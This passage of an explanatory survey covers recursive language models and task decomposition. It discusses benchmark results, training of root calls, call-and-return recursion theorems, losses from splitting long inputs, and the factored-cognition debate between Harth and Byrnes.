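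Newer models aren't always better at this task. GPT-5.2 scored only 23.1, mainly because it often declined to answer. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. Other models reasoned for so long that they ran out of tokens before answering. An RLM might help with both problems because it never has to process the whole list in one response.

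The other half of OOLONG is harder to split. Its questions are about transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours at a time. A model may have to count, for instance, how many times they rolled dice or cast a certain spell. The players may discuss one spell over many turns, return to it much later, or agree that an earlier event didn't happen, so whether a line counts can depend on something said long before.

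Bertsch and colleagues tried an agent that used GPT-5 to search these transcripts and run code, for up to five steps. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 did with the whole transcript in one call, and nearly 18 points lower when there were two transcripts. This agent only retrieved lines and didn't call a model on every part, so an RLM might do better.

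## Training models to recurse, and whether the skill transfers

None of the models in the main RLM tests had been trained to recurse, and some wrote faulty code or split their inputs badly. If splitting and combining are generic skills, training on one kind of task should help a model with others. Wu and colleagues found limited transfer, in that training on the start of a book helped with later chapters, but every task was to summarize text. In more recent experiments, training on short inputs has helped models with much longer ones and, in a few cases, with new subjects whose problems split in the same way. There is much less evidence that training helps with problems that must be split differently.

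Some of the research instead concerns what a recursive model could compute if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were ideal. A model may be able to express a solution that training would never lead it to, so a proof about what it can express doesn't show whether it will learn to split tasks well.

### Training the first call

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the much larger Qwen3-Coder. They ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM three times on each of 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, a benchmark with long inputs, and discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left about 1,000. After learning to reproduce the turns in these runs, Qwen3-8B did better as an RLM on all four of the paper's main benchmarks, none of which it had trained on. The median relative gain was 28.3%, which would raise a score of 24 to about 31. The trained model also finished more than three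 times as fast.

The training covered only the root call, which writes the program. Qwen3-8B without this training handled the calls that read the pieces. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a general model can already handle those calls because they are ordinary requests, and that the hard part is learning to act as the root.

Training the root is the right way to test the general claim, because the root chooses the split. But the root also has to write working code and follow the system's format. Even Qwen3-Coder misused the label for a final answer in 16% of its turns, and the label for returning a variable in 13%. The researchers corrected these mistakes with a program before training, which made the trained model much better. Some of the 28.3% therefore probably came from learning to operate the system. That skill is useful on any task, but the published scores don't separate it from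 skill at splitting.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) argues that splitting, solving and judging subtasks each need their own training signal. When a model invents its own subtasks, nobody has the right answers to them, so a reward for the final result gives little guidance about which subtasks were good. The paper's model, which learns to write criteria for judging its subtasks, beat other recursive agents by an average of 5.38 points on one set of text-based tasks and 13.14 on another. The paper attributes most of the gain to learning to judge, which also made the model better at solving the subtasks.

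In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to count and reproduce passages hidden in a long text. The training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two hidden passages, and the test inputs had 512,000 to 1 million tokens and eight passages. The model's scores on the long inputs rose as it trained on the short ones.

That is a large jump in length, but it may have required little skill at delegating. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) later trained several systems on short versions of the same task. An agent that could write code but not call other models also did well on the longer versions, because a program that finds passages in a short text can work unchanged on a long one.

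### A model that opens its own subtasks

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, from March 2026, studies call-and-return models, which have no code environment and write out their subtasks themselves, one at a time. Zhang and colleagues' "recursive language model" instead makes its calls from a program, but a paper from September 2026 uses the same name for call-and-return models.

The model writes until it produces either a subtask or an answer, each enclosed in special markers. A subtask pauses the current context and opens a fresh one that contains only that subtask. An answer closes the current context, and the paused one below it receives the answer but not the reasoning that led to it. The contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the top one.

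One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about scientists who may or may not join a project. Four of its conditions matter here:

1. Alice joins or Carol doesn't.
2. Alice doesn't join or Carol does.
3. At least one of them joins.
4. At least one of them doesn't.

The model has to determine whether any set of decisions satisfies them all. The first half of the search goes like this:

| Contexts on the stack, with the top one last | What the model does |
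|---|---|
| Puzzle | Opens the subtask "Alice joins" |
| Puzzle → Alice joins | Opens the subtask "Alice joins, Carol joins" |
| Puzzle → Alice joins → Alice joins, Carol joins | Finds that condition 4 fails and returns "No" |
| Puzzle → Alice joins | Returns "No", since condition 2 doesn't let Carol stay out |
| Puzzle | Opens the subtask "Alice doesn't join" |

The last subtask also ends in "No", because condition 3 then requires Carol to join and condition 1 forbids it, so the puzzle has no solution. When the root tries the second case, it retains only the answer "No" from the first.

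### What a limited context can compute

The paper's main theorem is about how much such a model can compute when every context has a maximum length. Let *n* be the length of the input and *S*(*n*) the maximum, which must be at least *n*. If recursion can go as deep as necessary and the model can write as much as it likes, then

TIME(2^O(*S*(*n*))) ⊆ RM(O(*S*(*n*)), ∞, ∞).

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps exponential in *S*(*n*). The right side is the set that call-and-return models can solve with contexts of length about *S*(*n*) and no limit on recursion depth or the total amount of text they write. The O means constant factors don't count. With the same context, a model that can't open subtasks is limited to problems that take roughly *S*(*n*)² steps. Doubling the context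 roughly quadruples the number of steps within reach without recursion, but squares it with recursion.

The proof breaks a long computation into small questions. The machine's state at step 1,000,000 depends on its state at step 999,999 and the symbol it was reading then. The model finds each of these through a separate question, which leads to others about earlier steps, back to the start. Each context has to hold only the input, a few short answers, and numbers giving a step and a place in the machine's memory. Those numbers are short even for an enormous computation, since 20 binary digits can count a million steps.

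This saves context, but the recursion may have to go as deep as the computation is long. The same questions also come up repeatedly, and because the basic model cannot store the answers, the amount it writes can grow enormously.

The theorem also assumes an idealized network that does exact arithmetic and never makes a mistake. Every context must have room for the input, so this kind of recursion doesn't help with a novel too long for the context window. Most important for the general claim, the network's weights already contain the rules of the machine it imitates. The theorem is therefore a language-model version of the older point that a tree of tiny questions can run any program once somebody has written it, and it concerns only what a model can express.

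### Learning to follow a solver's split

In both of the paper's experiments, a conventional program chose the splits and the models learned to reproduce them.

In the first, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on records of a solver working through puzzles like the one about Alice and Carol. The training puzzles had at most 30 conditions. On 100 new puzzles at each level, the model got 98% of the easy ones, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones right. The hard puzzles had 31 to 50 conditions, and guessing would score 50% on them. GPT-4o and three other larger models scored between 46.4% and 52.9% on the hard puzzles, but they were only prompted, not trained on the solver's method. The researchers didn't train the small model to write the same search in a single context, so the scores don't show how much separate contexts helped. The model also never had to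 work from only part of a puzzle, because every context included all of it.

The second experiment includes the missing comparison. The researchers trained a tiny network (about 3 million parameters) to work out which player can force a win in 4 × 4 Go. Three versions of the network learned from the same solver's proofs, each in a different format. Chain of thought kept everything in one growing text. PENCIL also used a single context but could erase finished work and keep the result. The call-and-return model gave each position its own context.

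| Format | Proofs like those in training | Longer proofs | Longest context for proofs like those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 tokens |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 tokens |
| Call-and-return | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 tokens |

Each percentage is the share of proofs in which the network predicted every token correctly. The longer proofs took 316 contexts on average, compared with about 35 in training. A score of 38.5% over that many contexts corresponds to getting each one right about 99.7% of the time. But the test supplied the correct earlier text at every step, so it doesn't measure how often the network could complete a long proof by itself.

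When the networks worked by themselves on positions like those in training, they named the right winner more than 96% of the time in all three formats. The formats differed more in how often a valid proof led to the answer: 81.6% of positions with chain of thought, 90.6% with PENCIL and 96.9% with call-and-return. On a board this small, a network can often name the winner without a correct search.

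### Why hiding the parent task could help

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, the September paper, offers a reason for the advantage on longer problems. It compares two learners trained on the same runs of a call-and-return model. One reads the whole record of the run, as in chain of thought, and the other reads only the current context.

The explanation starts from the idea that learners prefer the simplest rule that fits their examples. Suppose a learner has to recognize strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and trains only on strings of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. Memorizing them can be simpler than learning to compare the counts of zeros and ones, but it fails on every longer string that qualifies.

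A full record of a calculation contains many more shortcuts of this kind. If some intermediate value always equals the final answer in the training examples, a learner can copy that value instead of doing the calculation. It will then give wrong answers when the two differ. A learner that sees the intermediate value only within the subproblem it belongs to can't learn this shortcut.

The paper proves two results. First, a learned rule that fits the training examples and uses only the current context will be right on any new problem made up entirely of contexts from training, however long the problem is. Second, if the simplest rule that fits the full records is simpler than any rule that uses only the current context, the learner with the full records must fail on some subproblem from its own training when that subproblem appears alone.

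Both results require that the answer to a subproblem depend only on how the subproblem is stated. This condition failed for the leaf call that mistook a dance for a marriage in *Pride and Prejudice*, because it needed the surrounding text. The first result also gives no guarantee for new kinds of subproblem, and real training only roughly favours the simplest rule.

The paper also proves that a network reading the full record can express the right rule almost as simply, by picking out the current subproblem and ignoring the rest. So when the test problems resemble the training problems, isolation has little advantage in theory, and in the experiments chain of thought caught up once it had enough examples. On unfamiliar problems, the network may fail because it has learned a different rule, even though it could represent the right one.

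The experiments used small networks trained from scratch to evaluate expressions such as add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)), keeping only the last digit of each result. Here, sum_of_squares(2, 3) gives 3, double(4) gives 8, and adding them gives 1. Even this short expression produces a record of 100 tokens, or 11 training examples when each contains only one context. In the main test of length, the networks trained on records of up to 595 tokens.

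| Length of the full record | Call-and-return | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| About 300 to 595 tokens | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 595 to 745 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 745 to 890 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1,190 to 1,490 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 1,785 to 2,975 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 2,975 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On the longest records, chain of thought did no better than guessing a digit, and shortcuts may not be the only reason. These networks learn a separate code for each position in a text, and the chain-of-thought network wasn't trained on positions far beyond 595. The call-and-return network's contexts stayed short, so it rarely needed unfamiliar positions. When the researchers excluded problems with a context longer than any in training, its score on the longest records rose from 76.4% to 85.0%.

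A further set of tests is better evidence for the theory. The researchers planted six different shortcuts in the training problems, then removed the coincidence that made each one work, without changing the form of the problems. Chain of thought fell from nearly perfect scores to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and most of its answers were the ones the shortcut would give. Call-and-return scored between 86.0% and 99.7%. The researchers had designed the shortcuts to be invisible from inside a subproblem, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often such shortcuts occur in ordinary training data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in a large model, where withholding a user's wrong hint from the leaf calls made the hint less harmful.

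In all these tests, the function definitions specified how to split each expression. The networks had to learn those definitions and apply them to longer problems, but they didn't have to work out how to split an unfamiliar problem.

### From one subject to another

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested something closer to the general claim by using reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, either alone or inside one of several systems, including an RLM. As in the earlier experiments, they trained only the RLM's root call.

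The model was trained on short versions of six tasks, then tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. On its own, the model often scored higher in training than the RLM, but its improvement carried over less well to long inputs. The RLM's scores on long inputs closely followed its training scores. Code alone was enough for some tasks, but OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs also required calls to a model.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab explain this with a property they call "locally in-distribution". A whole task can be new to a model even though each call receives a kind of input the model can already handle. A list eight times as long needs more calls, but each call can still get a short batch of lines. This is close to the September paper's first result, except that a large language model can also handle many subproblems it has never seen in exactly that form.

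They then changed the subject between training and testing:

- After learning to answer OOLONG questions about categories of trivia questions, the model answered questions about spam in inputs four times as long.
- After learning to find texts with similar writing styles, it looked for analogous mathematics problems.
- After learning to find social media posts that took a given position, it looked for errors in transcripts from language models.

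The RLM transferred best in all three cases. This is better evidence for a generic skill than the solver experiments, because the model learned from rewards instead of copying a fixed split, and its way of splitting tasks remained useful when the subject changed.

However, the researchers picked each pair of tasks because the same split works for both. A model that has learned to label every item and count the labels can do so for spam as well as trivia. The researchers found that the programs the root wrote for the new tasks were often very similar to successful ones from training. That fits their explanation, but it also suggests that the model reused a split it had learned rather than finding a new one.

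They also trained RLM-27B on easier artificial tasks, some of which used made-up replies instead of real calls. It outperformed Qwen3.8-27B in the same system by an average of 26.9% across eight difficult benchmarks, while using about half as many tokens. The benchmarks required several kinds of split, including searching, ranking, and processing every part of an input. But the researchers designed the training tasks to imitate what the model would see in real ones, so people still played a large part in deciding which splits it practised.

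## Where splitting a task loses information

Labelling every line and counting the labels works for spam as well as for trivia because the count depends only on each line's label. In other tasks, the calls that read the pieces leave out information required for the final answer. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to break down the losses from splitting and tests it on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, splitting generally helped on five of the six tasks and hurt on the sixth, identifying who is speaking in a dialogue.

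### Three sources of loss

In their system, a program cuts the input into pieces of equal length. A worker call reads each piece and returns a partial answer, and one more call combines the partial answers. Let S be the score of an answer, and let

- *y*\* be the correct answer,
- *a*\* be the best partial answers that workers could return in the required format, and *â* the ones they do return,
- *h*\* be the best available way of combining partial answers, and *h* the way the system combines them.

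The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is then a product of three ratios:

S(*h*(*â*)) / S(*y*\*) = [S(*h*\*(*a*\*)) / S(*y*\*)] × [S(*h*(*a*\*)) / S(*h*\*(*a*\*))] × [S(*h*(*â*)) / S(*h*(*a*\*))]

The first ratio is below 1 when even the best partial answers lack something the task needs. The second is below 1 when the combining call uses good partial answers poorly, and the third is below 1 when workers handle their own pieces badly.

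Suppose the correct answer scores 100. Perfect partial answers, perfectly combined, would score 90. The real combining call would get 72 from the same partial answers, and it gets 54 from the ones the workers actually return. The ratios are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, and their product is 0.54. If the loss at each stage is the negative logarithm of its ratio, the losses add up:

L(total) = L(task) + L(combining) + L(workers)

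With natural logarithms, that is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.288 = 0.616 in the example.

The formula holds for any positive scores because the middle terms cancel, so it can't be used to predict anything until somebody measures the ratios. Measuring them is difficult because nobody has a set of perfect partial answers for a novel. Xu and colleagues relied on indirect evidence, such as how the score changed with the size of the pieces.

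### Asking each piece a better question

One task is to find, for example, the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose the list is 3, 9, 14, 5, 7, 20 and the program splits it into (3, 9, 14) and (5, 7, 20). If each worker answers the original question for its own part, the first returns 9 and the second returns 7. The right answer is 5, which neither worker returned, so no way of combining their answers can recover it. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the combining call has 3, 9, 5 and 7, and the second smallest of these is 5.

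Taking the two smallest numbers from each piece always works, because a number with two smaller ones in its own piece can't be the second smallest in the whole list. Changing the question asked about each piece fixed the problem without changing how the list was split. Similarly, on OOLONG-Pairs, model calls sorted the lines into categories and code did the pairing.

How much a task loses by being split depends on what the workers are allowed to send back, so it isn't obvious which of the three ratios the bad question lowers. If workers must send back the second smallest number in their piece, even perfect workers return 9 and 7, and the loss comes from the task. If they can send back any short answer, perfect workers return two numbers each, and the loss comes from the instructions. Xu and colleagues count better instructions as an improvement in combining.

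This kind of repair may not recover the slowly built themes that OpenAI's 2021 summaries lost. Suppose a character's jealousy shows only when she is late to answer a letter in one chapter and doesn't laugh at a joke in another. Asking each worker for more details would help little, because dozens of other details would seem more important. A worker told to look for jealousy could report either sign in a few words, but the reason to look for it may become clear only from many chapters read together.

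This case also shows a gap in the definition of the "best" partial answers. Someone who had read the whole book could pick the two telling details and fit them into a short message, but a worker with a single chapter could not. Splitting the task loses almost nothing if "best" means the best that a reader of the whole book could write, but it loses a great deal if "best" means the best that a worker with one chapter could write.

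In the experiments, Xu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 72B as a planner to write the questions. They gave it the original task, told it that the input would be split, and asked it to write instructions for the workers and for the call that combines their outputs. They used the same request for every task, so this step was generic. The planner then revised its instructions once, using some examples that the system had got wrong.

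The model came up with the two-smallest question itself, but it did worse on a multiple-choice question about how people plan to dress for a master's graduation. It told each worker to focus on one of the four options without saying which, and it asked the combining call to describe popular trends. Neither instruction clearly leads to a choice among A, B, C and D.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

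Xu and colleagues adapted their tasks from two benchmarks. The table compares processing 128,000 tokens in one pass with processing them in eight pieces of 16,000. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for open questions and summaries, which are scored by word overlap.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, one pass | GPT-4o-mini, pieces | Llama 3.1 70B, one pass | Llama 3.1 70B, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
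| Look up the value stored under a key | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Find the *k*th smallest or largest number | 11 | 50 | 9 | 57 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 23 | 37 | 56 | 63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 31 | 44 | 23 | 26 |
| Summarize a book | 13 | 15 | 19 | 24 |
| Name the hidden speaker in a dialogue | 19 | 15 | 18 | 7 |

The gains on the first two tasks are very large, but a few lines of ordinary code could do both perfectly. The gains on summaries are small, and word overlap is a rough measure of a summary's quality. Some of the improvement may come from the planner's instructions rather than from shorter inputs, since on the number task and the multiple-choice questions those instructions clearly beat simpler ones that told each worker to do the original task on its own piece.

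The number task is the clearest case of weaker models outperforming a stronger one. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at its release in 2024, found the right number 33% of the time in one pass. GPT-4o-mini and Llama did better when the text was split, at every piece size tested from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 100% in one pass on the value-lookup task, so splitting could at best match it. Xu and colleagues report that splitting equalled or beat the best one-pass model on every task except the dialogues.

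In the dialogue task, the model has to infer a character's name that has been hidden in a script. The clues may be far apart, such as when the character speaks in one scene and other people talk about them in another. Llama's score rose steadily with the size of the pieces, from 4% at 1,000 tokens to 13% at 32,000 and 17% at 64,000. A single pass over the whole script scored only 18%, so the task was hard even without splitting. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference to the dialogue scores, which suggests that awkwardly placed cuts weren't the problem.

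For the other tasks, medium-sized pieces were often best. Small pieces separate facts that belong together, and large ones are harder for a worker to read accurately. On open questions, Llama scored 44 with pieces of 1,000 tokens, 63 with 16,000 and 41 with 64,000. These two effects don't fully explain the scores, because Llama scored 56 when it read the whole text in one pass, higher than it did with 64,000-token pieces.

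Choosing a size required little knowledge of the task. Xu and colleagues tried each size on ten sample documents and kept the one that scored highest. On open questions and summaries, the chosen size scored within a point of the best size for all three models tested this way.

### Whether splitting must win on long inputs

Xu and colleagues also prove, under two assumptions, that splitting a long enough input does better than processing it in one pass, even if the workers are weaker models. They assume that the loss from one pass grows faster than in proportion to the input's length, and that each piece, with its share of the work of combining, adds no more than a fixed amount of loss. The bound on the loss from splitting then grows only in proportion to the input's length, so the loss from one pass eventually exceeds it.

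The first assumption can be tested against their own published scores. It holds only if the loss from one pass, −ln(score), on the whole more than doubles each time the input doubles. The last column shows how much this loss grew between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, calculated here from those scores.

| Task and model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Growth in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
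| Find a number, GPT-4o | 63% | 54% | 33% | 1.8 times |
| Find a number, GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 37% | 11% | 2.2 times |
| Find a number, Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 39% | 9% | 2.6 times |
| Look up a value, GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | No loss |
| Look up a value, GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 86% | 60% | 3.4 times |
| Look up a value, Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 91% | 15% | 20 times |

The proposition needs the assumption to hold for the stronger model, GPT-4o, but at these lengths only the two weaker models fit it. As the input grew 128-fold, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's loss on the number task grew only 2.8-fold. The loss was rising more steeply towards the end, so it might have passed the threshold on longer inputs, but GPT-4o could not take more than 128,000 tokens.

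The assumption must also eventually fail on some tasks as inputs get longer. On four-choice questions, for example, guessing with equal probability gets a quarter of the answers right and gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Once a model's performance has fallen to chance, a longer input can't make it worse.

Splitting a task can win in this sense and still score badly. A small loss on each piece can compound until almost none of the score is left, and that would still count as a win under the proposition if the one-pass score were lower.

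Splitting beat GPT-4o on the number task for a different reason. Few of the errors on individual pieces affected the final answer. GPT-4o-mini was right 71% of the time on a single list of 1,000 tokens, and 49% of the time when the system combined 128 pieces of that size. The system would almost never have succeeded if it had needed a correct answer for every piece. But a mistake on one piece matters only if that piece contains one of the smallest or largest numbers in the whole list, and most pieces don't.

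All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. In the 2025 RLM tests with GPT-5, the input length at which splitting started to help varied a lot with the task. Those tests don't establish whether a newer model's loss grows faster than the length of its input, so the proposition's main assumption remains doubtful for strong models.

### Reporting back and leaving the meeting

The jealous character raises the broader question of whether anyone can understand a subject by collecting short reports from workers who each know part of it. Harth (2020) introduced a series of posts on this problem in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, where he suggested that a good subproblem has a short answer. For example, if a chess player asks how good a bishop move is, the answer may be "terrible", and she can use it without knowing the analysis behind it. But she can't compress what she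 learns from an hour of thinking about the position in the same way.

*Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, by Steve Byrnes, compared the calculations that models like GPT-3 perform with those he thought general intelligence requires. Byrnes later raised an objection in a comment on Harth's work on the forum LessWrong, describing human understanding as a huge number of small routines that mostly do nothing until a situation arises that they apply to. For example, a programmer can get by with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, even though it is sometimes false, because other knowledge, such as a warning about file paths, comes to mind when it matters.

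Byrnes compared this to a team meeting where somebody sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week without success, and then she speaks up. Under factored cognition, he wrote, a worker has to "present a report, and then leave", so the worker can't contribute if the discussion later turns to something they know about. He called himself "cautiously pessimistic", though he granted that the approach might work.

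Harth replied that he had come to similar conclusions about the brain, but that a problem needn't be unsolvable. He later conjectured that ordinary understanding already works by decomposition. Most people can't work out 12 × 17 in one step, so they work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend similarly asks what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. On his account, each step is opaque, as Byrnes said, but hard thinking consists of steps that produce subproblems as well as steps that solve them.

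Both could be right. A person who splits a problem in her head still has all the pieces, and everything she learned while working on them, when she reaches the next step. So the conjecture doesn't imply that a group of isolated workers could do as well.

One reply to Byrnes is to let workers be called back. In the version of the tree that Harth regarded as Christiano's standard one, a worker can ask the same helper further questions and can refer one helper to another. This can make a split work even if it fails when each worker reports only once. Suppose several workers divide up a list of a million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000,000 and have to find the median. Extending the two-smallest trick would require every worker to hand over its whole piece. But if a coordinator asks each worker how many of its numbers are at most 500,000, the total shows which half of the range contains the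 median. Repeating this about 20 times, halving the range each time, finds the median, and each worker only ever replies with a single count.

The coordinator in this example knows what to ask. The woman in the meeting spoke up without being asked, and her colleague had no reason to suspect that she knew anything relevant. A tree could reproduce this by sending every new idea to every worker for comment, but for a novel split into 200 pieces that takes 200 calls per idea. Having workers write down and pass on everything they have figured out would preserve more, but the notes might be as long as the original material, and some knowledge, like the French translator's, can't be written down.

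Information is also lost when a task is passed down to a worker. A worker who doesn't know what the question is for may misjudge which findings matter. Answering subquestions in separate calls made the strongest models slightly less accurate. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of a pizza chain that wants separate ordering apps for iPhone and Android. The second team's job is harder if it never sees the first team's design work. The participant expected useful ways of splitting problems to be common but to depend entirely on the problem, which comes close to denying that the generic moves are enough.

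Despite his conjecture, Harth ended up doubting that a tree of people with an hour each could become superintelligent. He thought that good questions come from answers to earlier ones, so that progress feeds on itself. If each answer adds a fraction *c* to what a person already understands, her understanding after *t* questions is

*f*(*t*) = (1 + *c*)^*t*

times what she started with. A worker with time for 50 questions that each add 10% multiplies her understanding about 117 times. Somebody who thinks alone for years may gain only a thousandth as much from each question, because she has no helpers to answer it fully. But she overtakes the worker after about 48,000 questions, and she can keep going. The formula is only a rough picture, since real progress comes in jumps, but it shows why a limit on the number of rounds could matter more than the quality of each answer.

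The worker could ask a helper which question to ask next. Harth argued that finding the ideal question is about as hard as solving the problem, and that a helper would first need an account of everything the worker had learned so far. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show a group solving something like a textbook's hardest exercise when each member was new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes. Before writing the series, he would have said 50% to 60%.

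One reply is that a large enough tree wouldn't have to reason the way a person does. If every worker has two helpers, a tree with 99 levels below the root contains about 10^30 workers, and it could try a huge number of splits instead of thinking of a good one. Nobody would run such a tree directly. Instead, a model would learn to imitate a worker assisted by copies of the previous model. Each round of training would add a level, so 99 rounds would be enough if the imitation were perfect, and perhaps a hundred times as many if it weren't. On this view, the full-sized tree could work even if Harth's prediction about small groups came true, which makes the view very hard to test with people.
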